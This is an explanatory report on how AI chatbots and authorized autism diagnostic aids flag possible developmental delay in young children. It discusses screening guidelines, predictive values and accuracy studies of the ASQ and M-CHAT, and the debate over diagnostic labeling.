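# Labeling risks when AI flags possible developmental delay

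## What a developmental flag is and which AI systems now give one

A developmental flag is any output that states or implies that a particular child may have a developmental problem. Doctors, nurses and preschool teachers have long given such flags, based on checklists or their own judgment. AI systems now give them too, some to clinicians with a regulator's authorization and others to parents in a chat window.

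The parent of a 20-month-old who has only a handful of words might type the child's age and words into a chatbot and ask whether this is normal. The chatbot may reply that children vary a great deal at this age. It may add that a hearing test and a talk with the pediatrician would be sensible, or it may bring up autism. The reply can flag a possible delay without using the word "delay", because advice to book an appointment soon implies that something could be wrong.

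Parents do ask chatbots whether their child is developing normally. *Is it a Reliable Guide* (Erol and Erol, 2026) collected written answers from 30 parents of children under three in Türkiye who already used AI tools for questions about their child. Several described checking whether their child's behavior was typical for its age. "I ask if their behaviors are normal for that month," one wrote. Another felt calmer and more in control after learning that a difficulty was part of normal development.

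### Delay as a cut on a scale

Developmental delay means performance well below the norm for the child's age in one or more areas: movement, speech and language, social skills, everyday tasks such as dressing, and cognition. Clinicians often define "well below" as 1.5 standard deviations below the average (the standard deviation measures how widely scores spread). On a test with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the cutoff is 77.5.

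If scores follow a bell curve, about 7% of children fall below such a cut in any given area, simply because of where the cut lies. More children meet the criterion of "one or more areas". If the five areas were independent, about 29% of children would fall below the cut in at least one. Children who are slow in one area tend to be slow in others, so the true share is lower, but still well above 7%.

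Two children who score 76 and 79 are far more like each other than like the average child, but the 77.5 cutoff classifies only the first as having a delay. Scores also contain measurement error. If a test has a reliability of 0.9, meaning that 90% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between children, a child whose true level is 80 would still score below the cutoff about three times in ten.

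The word "delay" suggests that a child will catch up, and some children do. For others the gap lasts, and they have a higher risk of later learning difficulties and behavioral problems. A single score at 20 months measures a child's development at that age, but it is very weak evidence of whether the child will catch up.

Clinicians diagnose autism spectrum disorder (ASD) from a pattern of differences in social communication together with restricted or repetitive behavior. A child can have either autism or a language delay without the other. The two are easy to confuse here because every AI device that US regulators have authorized specifically for this field concerns autism, while the parent of the 20-month-old asked about words.

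### Screening, surveillance, case finding and diagnosis

Screening uses a standard tool to look for delay in children nobody is worried about. In surveillance, a clinician follows a child's development over time, which includes asking the parents about their concerns. Case finding looks for delay in children at higher risk, such as those born very early, often without a specific tool. Diagnosis establishes whether a child has a particular condition. The other three only identify children who may need a diagnostic assessment.

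By these definitions, a chatbot that answers a worried parent is not screening, because the worry came first. The exchange is closer to case finding, or to the point in a checkup when the doctor asks about the parent's concerns, except that only the parent has seen the child. But some parents in Erol and Erol's study seem to have asked routinely, month by month, with no particular concern. For them, the chatbot comes close to serving as a screening test, though it has no standard set of questions or fixed cutoff.

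The same system therefore serves two groups of children with different base rates (the share of each group that has the condition). A sentence such as "this could be a sign of delay" is more likely to be true in the group whose parents were already worried, even if the wording is the same for both.

### The numbers that describe a flag

Suppose a clinic sees 200 children after a parent or doctor raised a concern about each of them. A tool flags some of them, and specialists then assess all 200 without knowing the tool's results. The counts are invented.

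| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 64 | 24 | 88 |
| Not flagged | 16 | 96 | 112 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

The base rate is 80 out of 200, or 40%. Sensitivity is the share of children with the condition whom the tool flags, here 64 of 80, or 80%. Specificity is the share of children without the condition whom the tool does not flag, here 96 of 120, also 80%.

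The rows give two more measures. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged children who have the condition, 64 of 88, or 73%. Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged children who do not have it, 96 of 112, or 86%. A parent who has just received a flag needs the PPV, because sensitivity and specificity start from whether the child has the condition, which the parent does not yet know.

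The false-positive rate is the share of children *without* the condition who get a flag, which in this clinic is 24 of 120, or 20%. Readers can easily mistake it for the share of flags that are wrong, which is 24 of 88, or 27%. The two figures are close here, but they can differ widely in a group where few children have the condition.

Some tools give a probability instead of a yes or no. Such a tool is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often children have the condition, so about 30% of the children it gives a 30% probability should have it. Someone must still choose a referral threshold, the probability above which sending a child for assessment does more good than harm. A tool can also abstain, giving no result when the evidence is too weak.

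### How a flag becomes a label

A label is a named category, such as "autistic" or "developmentally delayed", that people attach to a child and that others know about. A flag is provisional and at first private. It becomes a label as people pass it on, and they tend to leave out the caveats.

Information can first be lost inside the tool, when it converts a score into a label. EarliPoint, an eye-tracking device that clinicians use in autism assessments, produces a numerical score. Innolitics' *EarliPoint Assessment*, which reproduces the device's US clearance documents, reports that the current version labels scores above 0 and up to 3 "borderline" and other scores positive or negative. The previous version had no borderline category, so every child who completed the test was labeled positive or negative. The documents are inconsistent about whether the output is itself a diagnosis. They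 define the product as an aid to diagnosis, but also describe software that "outputs a diagnosis of the patient's ASD status".

A parent who hears the label may repeat it to a partner or a grandparent. It can also enter the child's medical record, either directly from a clinician's device or through a parent who reports a chatbot's remark. *ChatGPT and your child's health*, a guide from the Californian children's hospital CHOC, tells parents always to share what ChatGPT gave them with the child's doctor. This is sensible advice, but a chatbot's guess can then end up in the child's chart, where later readers may see it without the conversation behind it.

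Teachers learn of the flag from enrollment forms, reports or the parents. Sometimes a child must be given a category before getting any help. US special education law, for example, lets states use "developmental delay" as a ground of eligibility for children aged three through nine. The child learns last, by overhearing others talk or by being the one who leaves the room for extra sessions. By then, people may have shortened "may be a little behind in speech at 20 months" to "delayed".

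Many flags never get this far, and the earlier a flag is dropped, the less it resembles a label. A parent can close the chat and tell no one, or an assessment can clear the child before any teacher hears of the flag.

### Who receives the output, and what the maker claims

**Authorized diagnostic aids** are for clinicians. The FDA (2022), the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, created a legal class for them, the "pediatric Autism Spectrum Disorder diagnosis aid". They are prescription devices that supply "a statistical estimate of whether an individual may have ASD" (FDA slides, 2025). The class requires the maker to test the device against a reference method of diagnosis and report its sensitivity, specificity, and positive and negative predictive value. The labeling must explain each output and how the maker chose the cutoffs, and must state that the device is not a stand-alone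 diagnostic.

The first product in the class was Cognoa's ASD Diagnosis Aid, now called Canvas Dx. The FDA authorized it for children from 18 months through 5 years who are at risk of developmental delay because a parent, caregiver or clinician has a concern, and only for use alongside the child's history and other clinical evidence. EarliPoint tracks where a child looks while watching short social videos. The software uses this to produce an autism result and scores for social disability, verbal ability and nonverbal ability. The FDA cleared the current version on March 5, 2026, raising the upper age limit from 30 months to 95 months, just under 8 years. *K243558*, an entry in an unofficial database of FDA clearances, lists a newer device in the class, Argus Cognitive's Neurora, with a date of October 2026.

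Canvas Dx and EarliPoint are both for children whose development has already raised concern. They are diagnostic aids as defined above, so a clinic that ran either one on every toddler it saw would be using it outside its authorization.

**Research models** have no authorized user yet, and descriptions differ on whether they screen or diagnose. They read video, gaze or health records. Pappas (2026) describes one under the headline *How AI could make autism screening more accessible*. The model, CAMI-2DNet, comes from the University of Pennsylvania and the Kennedy Krieger Institute and measures from ordinary video how well a child imitates simple body movements. Five days earlier, the television station 6abc had covered a Penn autism tool, apparently the same one, in *University of Pennsylvania researchers develop AI tool to help speed autism evaluations* (2026), but gave the goal as a faster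 *diagnostic* tool for "clinics, schools and families". Princeton Engineering's *Digital screening tool distinguishes autism from ADHD* (2026) presents another research tool as an assistant for both screening and diagnosis that can identify autism in children who also have ADHD. Whether such a system screens or diagnoses depends on which children it is used on and what happens after the result, and neither is settled at the research stage.

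**School screening software** shows its output to a teacher or a school team. Running it on a whole class is screening in the strict sense, because nobody has raised concerns about most of those children. The flag is also much closer to becoming a label from the start, since the person who reads it teaches the child every day and decides who gets extra attention.

**General chatbots** reply directly to parents, and their makers say they don't replace doctors. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft's AI division, notes that Copilot "is not intended to replace professional medical advice". The FDA lists no general chatbot in its autism device class. Yet the parent of the 20-month-old asked for a judgment about one child, and nearly any useful answer contains one. Chatbots therefore give screening-like judgments, although they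 are not screening tools. They have no fixed questions, age range or published cutoff, and rewording the same worry can change the reply.

Parents use the answer in different ways. In Erol and Erol's study, a small group applied it more or less directly ("I implement the responses it gives"). More parents weighed it against what they knew of their child, and some used it to prepare for seeing a doctor. The sample was small and mostly university-educated, so it shows the range of responses but not how common each one is among parents.

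### How many parents ask chatbots

In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). 25% used them to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. The share using chatbots for at least one of these purposes was 40% among people aged 30 to 49, many of whom have children at home, but Pew did not report parents separately.

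Surveys that report on parents separately have found much higher numbers. Merck Manuals' *More than 3 in 5 Americans Use AI Tools for Medical Information* (2026) reports a Harris Poll in which 83% of parents of minors used AI for medical information, against 52% of other adults. Harris asked about AI tools and medical information of any kind, which is broader than what Pew asked, and its question about symptoms was about the parents' own. *AI and Parenting*, from the hospital Lurie Children's, reports an April 2026 survey of 1,004 US parents, 81% of whom had used AI for some parenting task. The most common use was health or medical information, at 53%, though it is unclear whether that is a share of all parents or only of those who used AI. About 31% had at some point followed AI advice over their own instincts, and 30% of that group had done so on a health matter, or about 9% of all the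 parents. Lurie Children's does not explain how it found its respondents. Pew's panel represents the whole adult population, so its 40% for the 30-to-49 group is the safer guide to how many parents use AI for health, even if it is somewhat low.

None of these surveys counted questions about a child's development. The closest evidence comes from Costa-Gomes and colleagues, who used software to sort more than 500,000 health conversations with Copilot from January 2026. One in seven conversations about symptoms or conditions concerned someone other than the user, such as a child, a partner or an aging parent. "Infant/child health and development" made up 6.8% of symptom questions, level with questions about the safety of medicines. That category includes illnesses such as fevers, so the share about development is smaller, but by an unknown amount. Symptom questions also rose in the evening and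 at night, when parents are least able to reach a doctor.

Chatbot use is also common among families who already have a diagnosis. *Generative AI use and social disparities in pediatric rehabilitation*, a 2026 survey in Türkiye, found that 28.4% of parents of children with speech and language disorders had used ChatGPT for information about the disorder. Parents with a postgraduate degree had about five times the odds of using it compared with those who had finished high school or less. Parents whose children attended therapy were more likely to use it than those whose children never had, so parents in this group seem to have used the chatbot more often in addition to professional help than instead of it.

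## Three positions on flagging young children

The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the professional body of US pediatricians, recommends that doctors screen every toddler, including the many whose parents see nothing wrong. In 2016 the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care recommended against this. A smaller group of researchers objects instead to the habit of answering a child's difficulties with a diagnosis. They would offer help first and diagnose a disorder only if the help fails.

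All of them were writing about checklists and clinics, not chatbots. Their arguments still apply to AI tools because they mostly concern what happens to a child after a flag, which depends only partly on who or what raised it.

### Flag early and widely

The American Academy of Pediatrics' *autism spectrum disorder resources for pediatricians*, last updated in January 2026, schedules a general developmental screen for every child at 9, 18 and 30 months and an autism screen at 18 and 24 months. The US CDC lists the same ages for parents in *Developmental Monitoring and Screening*. In August 2025 the academy also recommended screens for mental, emotional and behavioral problems at 6, 12, 24 and 36 months, according to Contemporary Pediatrics (2025). A child who received all of these would have nine screens by the age of three.

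In *Promoting Optimal Development*, Lipkin and Macias (2020) make the academy's fullest case for the developmental part of this schedule. They report that doctors miss many children when they rely on judgment alone, and that without routine screening, at least half of children with developmental or behavioral disorders reach kindergarten before anyone detects the problem. Asking parents whether they are worried helps, but a child can have a serious delay that worries nobody. Lipkin and Macias want repeated screens because some skills, especially language, develop too late for a single early screen to test. If everyone waits until the child misses a major milestone, the family loses months of possible help.

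Acting quickly makes most sense if early childhood contains a sensitive period, when the brain learns certain things more readily than it will later. Six months of speech therapy at age two would then help more than six months at age four. Autism researchers make a similar argument in the protocol for *Connecting the Dots*, a randomized trial that combines screening with treatment and long-term follow-up. They cite studies in which children who began treatment earlier did better than those who began later. Such comparisons are hard to interpret unless children were randomly assigned to start early, because families who get help quickly may differ in other ways too.

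In *Evidence-Informed Milestones for Developmental Surveillance Tools*, Zubler, Wiggins and colleagues describe how an expert group applied the same thinking to the CDC's milestone checklists, which many parents use at home. One aim was to make clear the age by which most children reach each milestone, so that parents and doctors would be less inclined to wait and see.

Supporters also point to how many children current screening misses. Carr (2026), in *Most kids miss recommended screening for autism, speech delays*, reports that only about 36% of US parents of young children, and about 28% in New York, recalled filling out a developmental questionnaire in the previous year. The true rate is probably higher, because parents may forget a form or not know what it was for. In an earlier study, nearly two-thirds of pediatricians said they did some screening.

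Carr describes Valerie Gregory, a mother in Syracuse who took her son to all his checkups but had never seen such a questionnaire until she filled one out at a playgroup when he was about a year and a half old. It showed that he was behind on walking and far behind on speech. She credits the therapies that followed with giving him a much stronger start in school, though nobody can know how he would have done without them. But his regular checkups had not caught the delay, and the Canadian panel would leave children like him unscreened.

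Screening researchers are trying to reach such families outside the doctor's office. Dumont-Mathieu, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Autism Screening in Early Learning Programs*, screened children for autism where they already went for care. (Barton and co-author Deborah Fein helped develop the M-CHAT, the most widely studied autism checklist for toddlers.) Of the families they approached, 99% took part, and 93% of those whose child screened positive took the next steps. Every child who had an evaluation qualified for early intervention, publicly funded help for children under three.

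This result should reassure anyone who fears that screening mostly wastes families' time. But only 31% of the evaluated children received an autism classification. The rest qualified for some other reason, so for most of these families the flag identified a real need but the wrong condition. The result also doesn't show whether the children benefited from the help they qualified for.

The last argument is that screening everyone is fairer, because it doesn't depend on a parent's confidence, fluency in English or knowledge of what a two-year-old should be doing. So far, recommending universal screening has not been enough to achieve this fairness. Wallis, Guthrie and colleagues (2020), in *Adherence to screening and referral guidelines for autism spectrum disorder*, note that minority children still fare worse in both diagnosis and treatment, and they investigated whether doctors respond differently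 to a positive screen depending on who the child is. If they do, universal screening would shift the inequality from screening to follow-up.

### Do not screen children nobody is worried about

The Canadian Task Force, an independent panel of primary care clinicians and research methods experts, recommended against screening children aged one to four who show no apparent signs of delay and whose parents and clinicians have no concerns. A child counts as having no signs of delay if they have reached each milestone by the latest expected age. The panel called its recommendation strong and rated the evidence for it low quality.

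A strong recommendation can rest on low-quality evidence because the panel's grading system rates the two separately. The quality of evidence describes how likely further research is to change the estimates, while the strength of a recommendation describes how sure the panel is that one course of action is better. The panel had found no trial in which screening improved children's health, although one showed more and faster referrals. It judged the tools inaccurate enough to send many children without a delay for assessment, which would take specialists' time away from children with obvious difficulties. Because it saw these drawbacks and no demonstrated benefit, the panel had little doubt about its recommendation.

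It also acknowledged giving less weight to small studies suggesting that treatment helps some children with evident delays, and to the lack of research on the harms of screening or on what parents want. Someone who weighed these things differently could accept every finding in the guideline and still make a weaker recommendation.

The panel instead proposed surveillance at every visit, with an assessment for any child suspected of having a delay. Much of its disagreement with the AAP is about how well surveillance works in a fifteen-minute appointment. A questionnaire adds little if doctors are attentive, but it could add a lot if they are as inattentive as Gregory's son's doctors seem to have been.

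The UK National Screening Committee (UK NSC), which advises ministers and the National Health Service, doesn't recommend screening either. In *Autism*, the committee gives two reasons: no existing test is good enough for the general population, and nobody knows whether screening would improve the long-term outcomes of autistic children. The Exeter Test Group reviewed the question for the committee in *Screening for autism spectrum disorders* (2023). The committee archived the topic around the same time and will reopen it only if important new evidence appears.

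For developmental and behavioral problems in general, the committee relies on a review from May 2005, according to UK NSC's *Development & behaviour*. It adds that it is difficult to tell which children would benefit from treatment, a reason that is relevant to any AI tool. Because the review is more than twenty years old, the advice reflects the committee's view of the evidence up to 2005 and is little guide to anything since.

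The prevention group of Spain's primary care pediatricians, like the British and Canadian panels, opposes universal autism screening but supports screening children at high risk, according to *Screening for autistic spectrum disorder in early childhood*, a 2021 comparison of official positions.

### What "insufficient evidence" means

The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) is neither for nor against screening, though people often count it among the opponents. It grades preventive services for people without symptoms, and most US insurers must cover a service without a copay if it gets an A or B. In *Autism Spectrum Disorder in Young Children* (2016), the USPSTF gave screening at 18 to 30 months an I, for insufficient evidence. It explained that an I is not a position for or against screening, and that doctors should use their own judgment.

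The panel found adequate evidence that screening tests can detect autism in toddlers, and it judged the harms of screening and behavioral treatment to be small at most. But it found no evidence that treatment helps the children who would be identified only through screening. It reviewed 26 randomized trials of early behavioral treatment, most with only 20 to 40 children. The participants already had a diagnosis, and many had come from specialized autism programs. Children found by screening would probably be younger and have milder difficulties. They might gain just as much from treatment, or they might do well without it, and some programs take up to 40 hours a week.

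In 2024 the panel gave the same grade to screening for speech and language delay in children aged five or younger. The clinical summary, *Screening for Speech and Language Delay and Disorders in Children* (2024), mentions evidence that many young children with such a delay recover without intervention. A correct flag for a 20-month-old with a handful of words can therefore still lead to unnecessary treatment. Contemporary Pediatrics (2024) reported that research since the previous statement, in 2015, had not advanced enough to change the grade. The missing research included studies of labeling, stigma, parents' anxiety and overdiagnosis.

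The autism statement caused confusion from the start. The headline of Disability Scoop's *Federal Panel Rejects Universal Autism Screening* (2016) contradicts the article, which quotes the panel's explanation that an I is not a recommendation against screening. Live Science's *Ignore the Bad Advice*, an op-ed defending screening, describes the draft as no recommendation at all, despite its title. A chatbot trained on such coverage could easily tell a parent, falsely, that US experts advise against autism screening. It would be just as misleading to mention the AAP's schedule without saying that other expert panels disagree with it.

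Lipkin and Macias report the panel's finding accurately but still recommend autism screening "while research continues". So the AAP and the Canadian panel differ partly over the burden of proof. The AAP holds that developmental disorders are common and serious enough that doctors should look for them with the tools they have. The Canadian panel wants evidence of benefit before anyone tests a child who seems well. On its page about the preventive care schedule, the AAP calls the schedule a consensus. A trial can't settle who should bear the burden of proof, but a large one with a clear result would make the question much less important.

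Such a trial is harder to run in a country where the main professional body already recommends screening for everyone. The USPSTF suggested running it where screening is rare, for example by introducing screening in one region after another and using the regions that start later as a comparison group. Going by Carr's figures, many places in the US would qualify.

USPSTF's *Autism Spectrum Disorder in Young Children* (2021), published in June of that year, is the panel's research plan for updating its 2016 autism statement. The panel's website still listed the update as in progress in August 2026. Politics has slowed the panel's work. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. appointed eight of its 16 members in September 2026, according to Reuters' *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members* (2026). In November the panel held its first meeting on recommendations since March 2025,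 according to AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026). The three draft recommendations it considered covered cervical cancer, alcohol use and perinatal depression, so the 2016 autism statement still stands.

### A parent who is already worried

None of the advice against screening applies once a parent has a concern. The Canadian panel's recommendation excludes children whose parents have concerns, and the panel told clinicians to consider a fuller assessment for these children. The USPSTF said clinicians should listen carefully to worried parents and promptly use a validated tool, such as the M-CHAT. The AAP recommends an additional screen whenever anyone involved in the child's care raises a concern.

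When a parent is worried about a child's development, the three bodies agree closely that someone should check the child. A chatbot that cited the Canadian guideline to reassure this parent would be misapplying it, because the guideline does not cover children whose parents have concerns.

The dispute remains when the parent has no worry, as with the routine monthly checks in Erol and Erol's study, or when a chatbot raises a concern unprompted, such as when a parent asks about sleep and mentions in passing that the child doesn't point at things. The Canadian and British panels' objections apply in both cases.

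### Help according to need

Laura Batstra of the University of Groningen and Ernst Thoutenhoofd of the University of Gothenburg object to the diagnosis that a flag leads to. In *Discussing the ‘obsession’ with childhood disorder labelling*, they argue that names such as ADHD and autism are convenient terms for behavior that adults find troublesome. They contrast these diagnoses with that of an infection, where a doctor can identify a cause and choose an antibiotic that removes it. In their view, saying that a boy avoids other children because he is autistic explains very little, since avoiding other children is part of why someone called him autistic.

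They add that labels outlast the behavior they describe. In one study they cite, nearly 40% of 213 toddlers with an autism diagnosis no longer met the criteria at ages five to seven. They say about two-thirds of children diagnosed with ADHD no longer qualify for the diagnosis eight years later. They also think diagnosis shifts the blame for poverty, unsafe neighborhoods and bad schools onto children, who cannot refuse it.

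Batstra and Thoutenhoofd propose Stepped Diagnosis, in which families get easily available, low-key support as soon as there are serious concerns. A child receives a diagnosis only if the problems are very serious and that support has not helped.

Their evidence is uneven. The autism study also means that about 60% of the toddlers still met the criteria years later, which makes it hard to argue that the diagnosis identified nothing stable. They also report that psychiatric treatment increased the risk of substance abuse in a study that followed 1,420 children for years. But children who get treatment usually have worse problems to begin with, so this kind of study can't easily separate the effects of the treatment from those of the problems. Their proposal doesn't depend on this claim, because it requires only that support can work without a diagnosis, which US law already assumes.

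The Individuals with Disabilities Education Act (IDEA), the US special education law, covers children under three in Part C and older children in Part B. Under Part C, a child can qualify with either a measured delay in one or more areas of development or a diagnosed condition that is likely to cause one. Each state decides how large the measured delay must be. From age three, the school system takes over, and children can qualify for services there under the "developmental delay" category too. In New Jersey, for example, families concerned about a child of three or older contact a team in their local school district, according to Autism New Jersey's *Resources for Pediatricians*.

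Lipkin and Macias tell pediatricians that they can refer a child to early intervention without diagnosing a specific disorder, and that programs may offer some services before the evaluation is complete. A nine-month-old is too young for an autism diagnosis, but may still qualify because of a social or emotional delay. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Developmental Screening*, updated in May 2026, says that children should start getting help as soon as someone identifies a delay, without waiting for an autism evaluation.

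The strongest supporters of early flagging and the critics of labeling therefore agree on a practical step for different reasons. The AAP wants help to start at once because it believes early help works best. Batstra and Thoutenhoofd doubt that early treatment prevents later problems, and want light support mainly because it spares the child a diagnosis. In *To screen or not to screen* (2016), autism researcher Mayada Elsabbagh called for better ways to find children at risk and help them reach services, in place of the argument between the AAP and the USPSTF about screening everyone.

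Under IDEA, a child can get help without a diagnosis but still receives a label, "developmental delay". This label is milder than "autistic" because it leaves open the cause and how long the difficulty will last. A needs-based system also still depends on flags, because someone must first notice the child. Even after a referral, Lipkin and Macias note, only a minority of families in some places receive services.

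### The case for a correct name

Many autistic adults and parents of autistic children reject the idea that a diagnosis is mainly a burden. They argue that a correct diagnosis can help a child understand why a noisy classroom is unbearable when other children don't seem to mind it. It can replace labels the child would get anyway, such as "lazy" or "rude". It also helps families find others in the same position and gives them something to cite when a school is slow to make adjustments.

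Some of these benefits are concrete. Lipkin and Macias mention that children with an established disorder may qualify for disability payments and public insurance, and that their families can join parent-to-parent programs. When doctors find an underlying cause, they can also tell parents how likely a later child is to have the same condition. Services under a general label like "developmental delay" provide few of these benefits.

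Batstra and Thoutenhoofd accept that a diagnosis can bring relief but expect it to be temporary. Both sides are discussing a correct diagnosis that a clinician made after an assessment. The case for naming a condition is much weaker when a chatbot mentions autism after reading three typed sentences, because the label may well be wrong and doesn't give access to services or payments.

### The questions of fact that divide them

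Some of this disagreement is about values and would survive any amount of research. Much of it is about facts, though, and several of the disputed facts appear in the USPSTF's 2021 research plan. The panel now wants to know, for instance, whether it matters when help begins relative to the diagnosis, which is close to what the critics of labeling are asking. The main questions are these:

1. How many flagged children have a problem, and is it the problem the flag named? The Canadian panel expects too many false alarms. Screening researchers reply that many children who turn out not to be autistic need help for something else.
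2. Would parents or doctors soon have noticed the same children anyway? If so, screening gains a few months at most. Lipkin and Macias think that many would have gone unnoticed until school.
3. Does early help work for children whose difficulties are mild enough that nobody was worried? The trials of treatment mostly enrolled other children.
4. How many flagged children would catch up without help? The more who would, the weaker the case for acting quickly on a single flag.
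5. What does a false alarm, or a correct label, do to a child and a family? The USPSTF judged the harms of screening to be small, but on little evidence. Batstra and Thoutenhoofd list stigma and lower confidence among the harms of a diagnosis, while many autistic people describe relief.
6. Do parents and teachers treat a child differently after a flag, and does this change how the child develops? If lower expectations hold children back, some flags will come true because someone gave them.
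7. Does help reach children who have no diagnosis, and does it reach poor and minority families as often as others? A flag that leads to a waiting list has the costs of labeling and few of the benefits.

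## How often a flag is wrong

The Canadian panel opposed screening partly because it expected too many false alarms. The share of flags that are wrong depends on the tool's sensitivity, its specificity and the rate of delay among the children screened. Reports about a tool often give only the first two, although the rate of delay can matter more than either.

### From the base rate to the PPV

The Ages and Stages Questionnaire (ASQ) is a form on which parents report what their child can already do. The Canadian panel drew on a study of 331 children in primary care, about one in ten of whom had a delay. The ASQ flagged 82% of the children with a delay (its sensitivity) and did not flag 78% of those without one (its specificity).

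Suppose the parents of 1,000 such children fill it in. Of the 100 children with a delay, the questionnaire flags 82 and misses 18. Of the 900 without one, it flags 22%, which is 198. That makes 280 flags, of which 82 are right, so the PPV is 29%. As a formula:

- Right flags = base rate × sensitivity
- Wrong flags = (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)
- PPV = right flags ÷ (right flags + wrong flags)

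The same calculation is quicker with odds. Before anyone fills in the form, the odds that a child has a delay are 1 to 9. A flag multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, here 82 ÷ 22, or about 3.7. The odds become 3.7 to 9, which is again a probability of 29%.

The 198 children wrongly flagged are 22% of the children without a delay and 71% of the children flagged. A parent who reads that the questionnaire has a 22% false-positive rate may well conclude that a flag is 78% likely to be right, when the true figure is 29%. Journalists also confuse the two measures. Schenkman (2019), in *Standard screen misses majority of toddlers with autism*, reports that only 15% of the children flagged in a large study turned out to be autistic, and infers that the screen has a high false-positive rate, although the rate in that study was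 about 5%.

The false-positive rate alone doesn't measure how often a flag is wrong. In another study that the Canadian panel considered, the ASQ wrongly flagged 16% of unaffected children, fewer than the 22% in the first study. But only 13 of the 565 children had a delay. The questionnaire caught about 8 of them and flagged about 88 others, so roughly 92% of the flags were wrong.

The table applies the first study's sensitivity and specificity to groups of 1,000 children with different base rates.

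| Children with a delay | Right flags | Wrong flags | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16 | 216 | 7% |
| 10% | 82 | 198 | 29% |
| 20% | 164 | 176 | 48% |
| 40% | 328 | 132 | 71% |

The last row might describe children whose parents or doctors were already worried, but it probably makes the questionnaire look more accurate than it is. The worried parent also fills in the form, so the answers partly repeat the worry and add less new information than the formula assumes. The same caution applies to an AI model that judges a child from a worried parent's description.

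### How accurate the general questionnaires are

Sensitivity and specificity also vary from study to study. For *Comparative Accuracy of Developmental Screening Questionnaires*, Sheldrick, Marakovitz and colleagues recruited 1,495 families in the waiting rooms of ten pediatric offices in Massachusetts and gave every parent three questionnaires, including the ASQ. They then offered full developmental testing to all the children who failed any questionnaire and to a random tenth of those who passed all three.

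Each questionnaire flagged between 20.5% and 29% of the children, but only 35% to 60% of the children flagged by one were also flagged by a second. In children under three and a half, the ASQ had a specificity of 89%, higher than in the study behind the table. In older children its specificity was 92%, but it caught only 24% of those with mild delays. PEDS, a questionnaire that asks parents about their concerns, caught 62% of the older children with mild delays but wrongly flagged about a quarter of the older children without a delay. No questionnaire had a sensitivity above 70% except for severe delay, meaning a score below 70 on a test where the average is 100.

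Differences between countries can be even larger. *Measuring child development at the 2–2½-year health and development review in England* compares two studies of a combined version of PEDS. Its specificity was 83.9% in an American sample and 22.5% in a South African one, where it flagged more than three-quarters of the children without a delay. The studies used different reference tests and definitions of delay, which may explain part of the gap. A clinic or software company that assumes a specificity published for another population applies to its own could still be badly wrong.

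MDedge's *Ages and Stages Questionnaire a first step to find developmental delays* reports that a pooled analysis found the ASQ moderately sensitive and specific, and modestly useful. That seems true of the whole group of questionnaires.

### Autism screening in ordinary clinics

*Accuracy of Autism Screening in a Large Pediatric Network*, the study that Schenkman covered, is among the best evidence on how autism screening performs outside research projects. Guthrie, Wallis and colleagues included all 25,999 children who had a checkup between 16 and 26 months at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's clinics over four and a half years. The clinics screened 91% of them with the M-CHAT/F. The researchers followed the children's health records until they were between four and eight years old, and found autism diagnoses in 2.2%. Among the screened children, the M-CHAT/F had flagged 38.8% of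 those who were diagnosed with autism (its sensitivity), and 14.6% of those it flagged were diagnosed (its PPV).

*Autism Screening with Follow-Up Overidentifies Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Shaughnessy, 2020) gives the screen's specificity as 94.9%. At a base rate of 2.2%, 22 of 1,000 toddlers are autistic. The screen flags about 9 of them and about 50 of the other 978, so about 50 of every 59 flags are wrong.

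Passing the screen gave parents very little added reassurance that their child was not autistic. Shaughnessy calls the screen effective for ruling autism out because 98.6% of the children who passed were not autistic, but that is less than one percentage point above the 97.8% for all the children. Among the autistic children, 61% passed.

The 14.6% is hard to interpret for two reasons. Nearly 60% of the toddlers who should have had a follow-up interview never got one, according to Schenkman, and an interview might have cleared some of them. The study also counted a flag as wrong if the child's record contained no autism diagnosis by the end of follow-up, and some children are diagnosed later. Still, a second large study had similar results. *Failure points in the early autism identification pathway* (Kurmashev and Karaieva, 2026) describes a cohort of 36,233 toddlers in which the M-CHAT had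 a sensitivity of 33.1% and a PPV of 17.8%. Staff there often skipped the interview too.

Pooled research studies give better numbers. dos Santos, Barreto and colleagues (2024), in *Screening and diagnostic tools for autism spectrum disorder*, combined six studies of the revised checklist and found a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 98%. They calculate that a flagged child has a 42% chance of being autistic at a base rate of 2%. This estimate is very imprecise, because the 95% confidence interval for their likelihood ratio runs from 6 to 205, which puts the PPV anywhere between 11% and 81%. A larger analysis of 50 studies found a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 94%, though The Transmitter's *Journal Club* says in a headline that the analysis "oversells" the tool. Even if those figures held in Philadelphia, about three-quarters of the flags there would be wrong.

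Researchers overestimate sensitivity when they assess only the children who fail a screen, because they cannot find the ones it missed. Lassebro, Morin and colleagues (2026) note in *Modified Checklist for Autism in Toddlers in a Neonatal High-Risk Population* that the pooled sensitivity of 83% drops to 57% in primary care when the analysis includes only studies that checked registers or medical records.

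A Swedish study followed 2,178 children who had been extremely premature or had other serious problems at birth. Of these, 6.1% later received an autism diagnosis, and the M-CHAT's PPV was 31.4%, about twice the Philadelphia figure. The higher base rate of autism accounts for practically all of the difference. The checklist caught more of the autistic children in Sweden (62.4%), but it also wrongly flagged more of the others (8.8%, against 5.1% in Philadelphia). These differences nearly cancel out, and the likelihood ratio is between 7 and 8 in both places. If the Philadelphia screen had kept its own sensitivity and specificity but faced the Swedish base rate, its PPV would have been about 33%.

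A screen for an uncommon condition can avoid a low PPV only if its specificity is very high. Kurmashev and Karaieva describe an Australian surveillance program that checked children's social attention and communication between 12 and 24 months. Its PPV was 82.6%, and its specificity of 99.6% means it wrongly flagged about 4 in every 1,000 unaffected children, compared with 51 in Philadelphia. But it missed nearly four in ten autistic children at that age.

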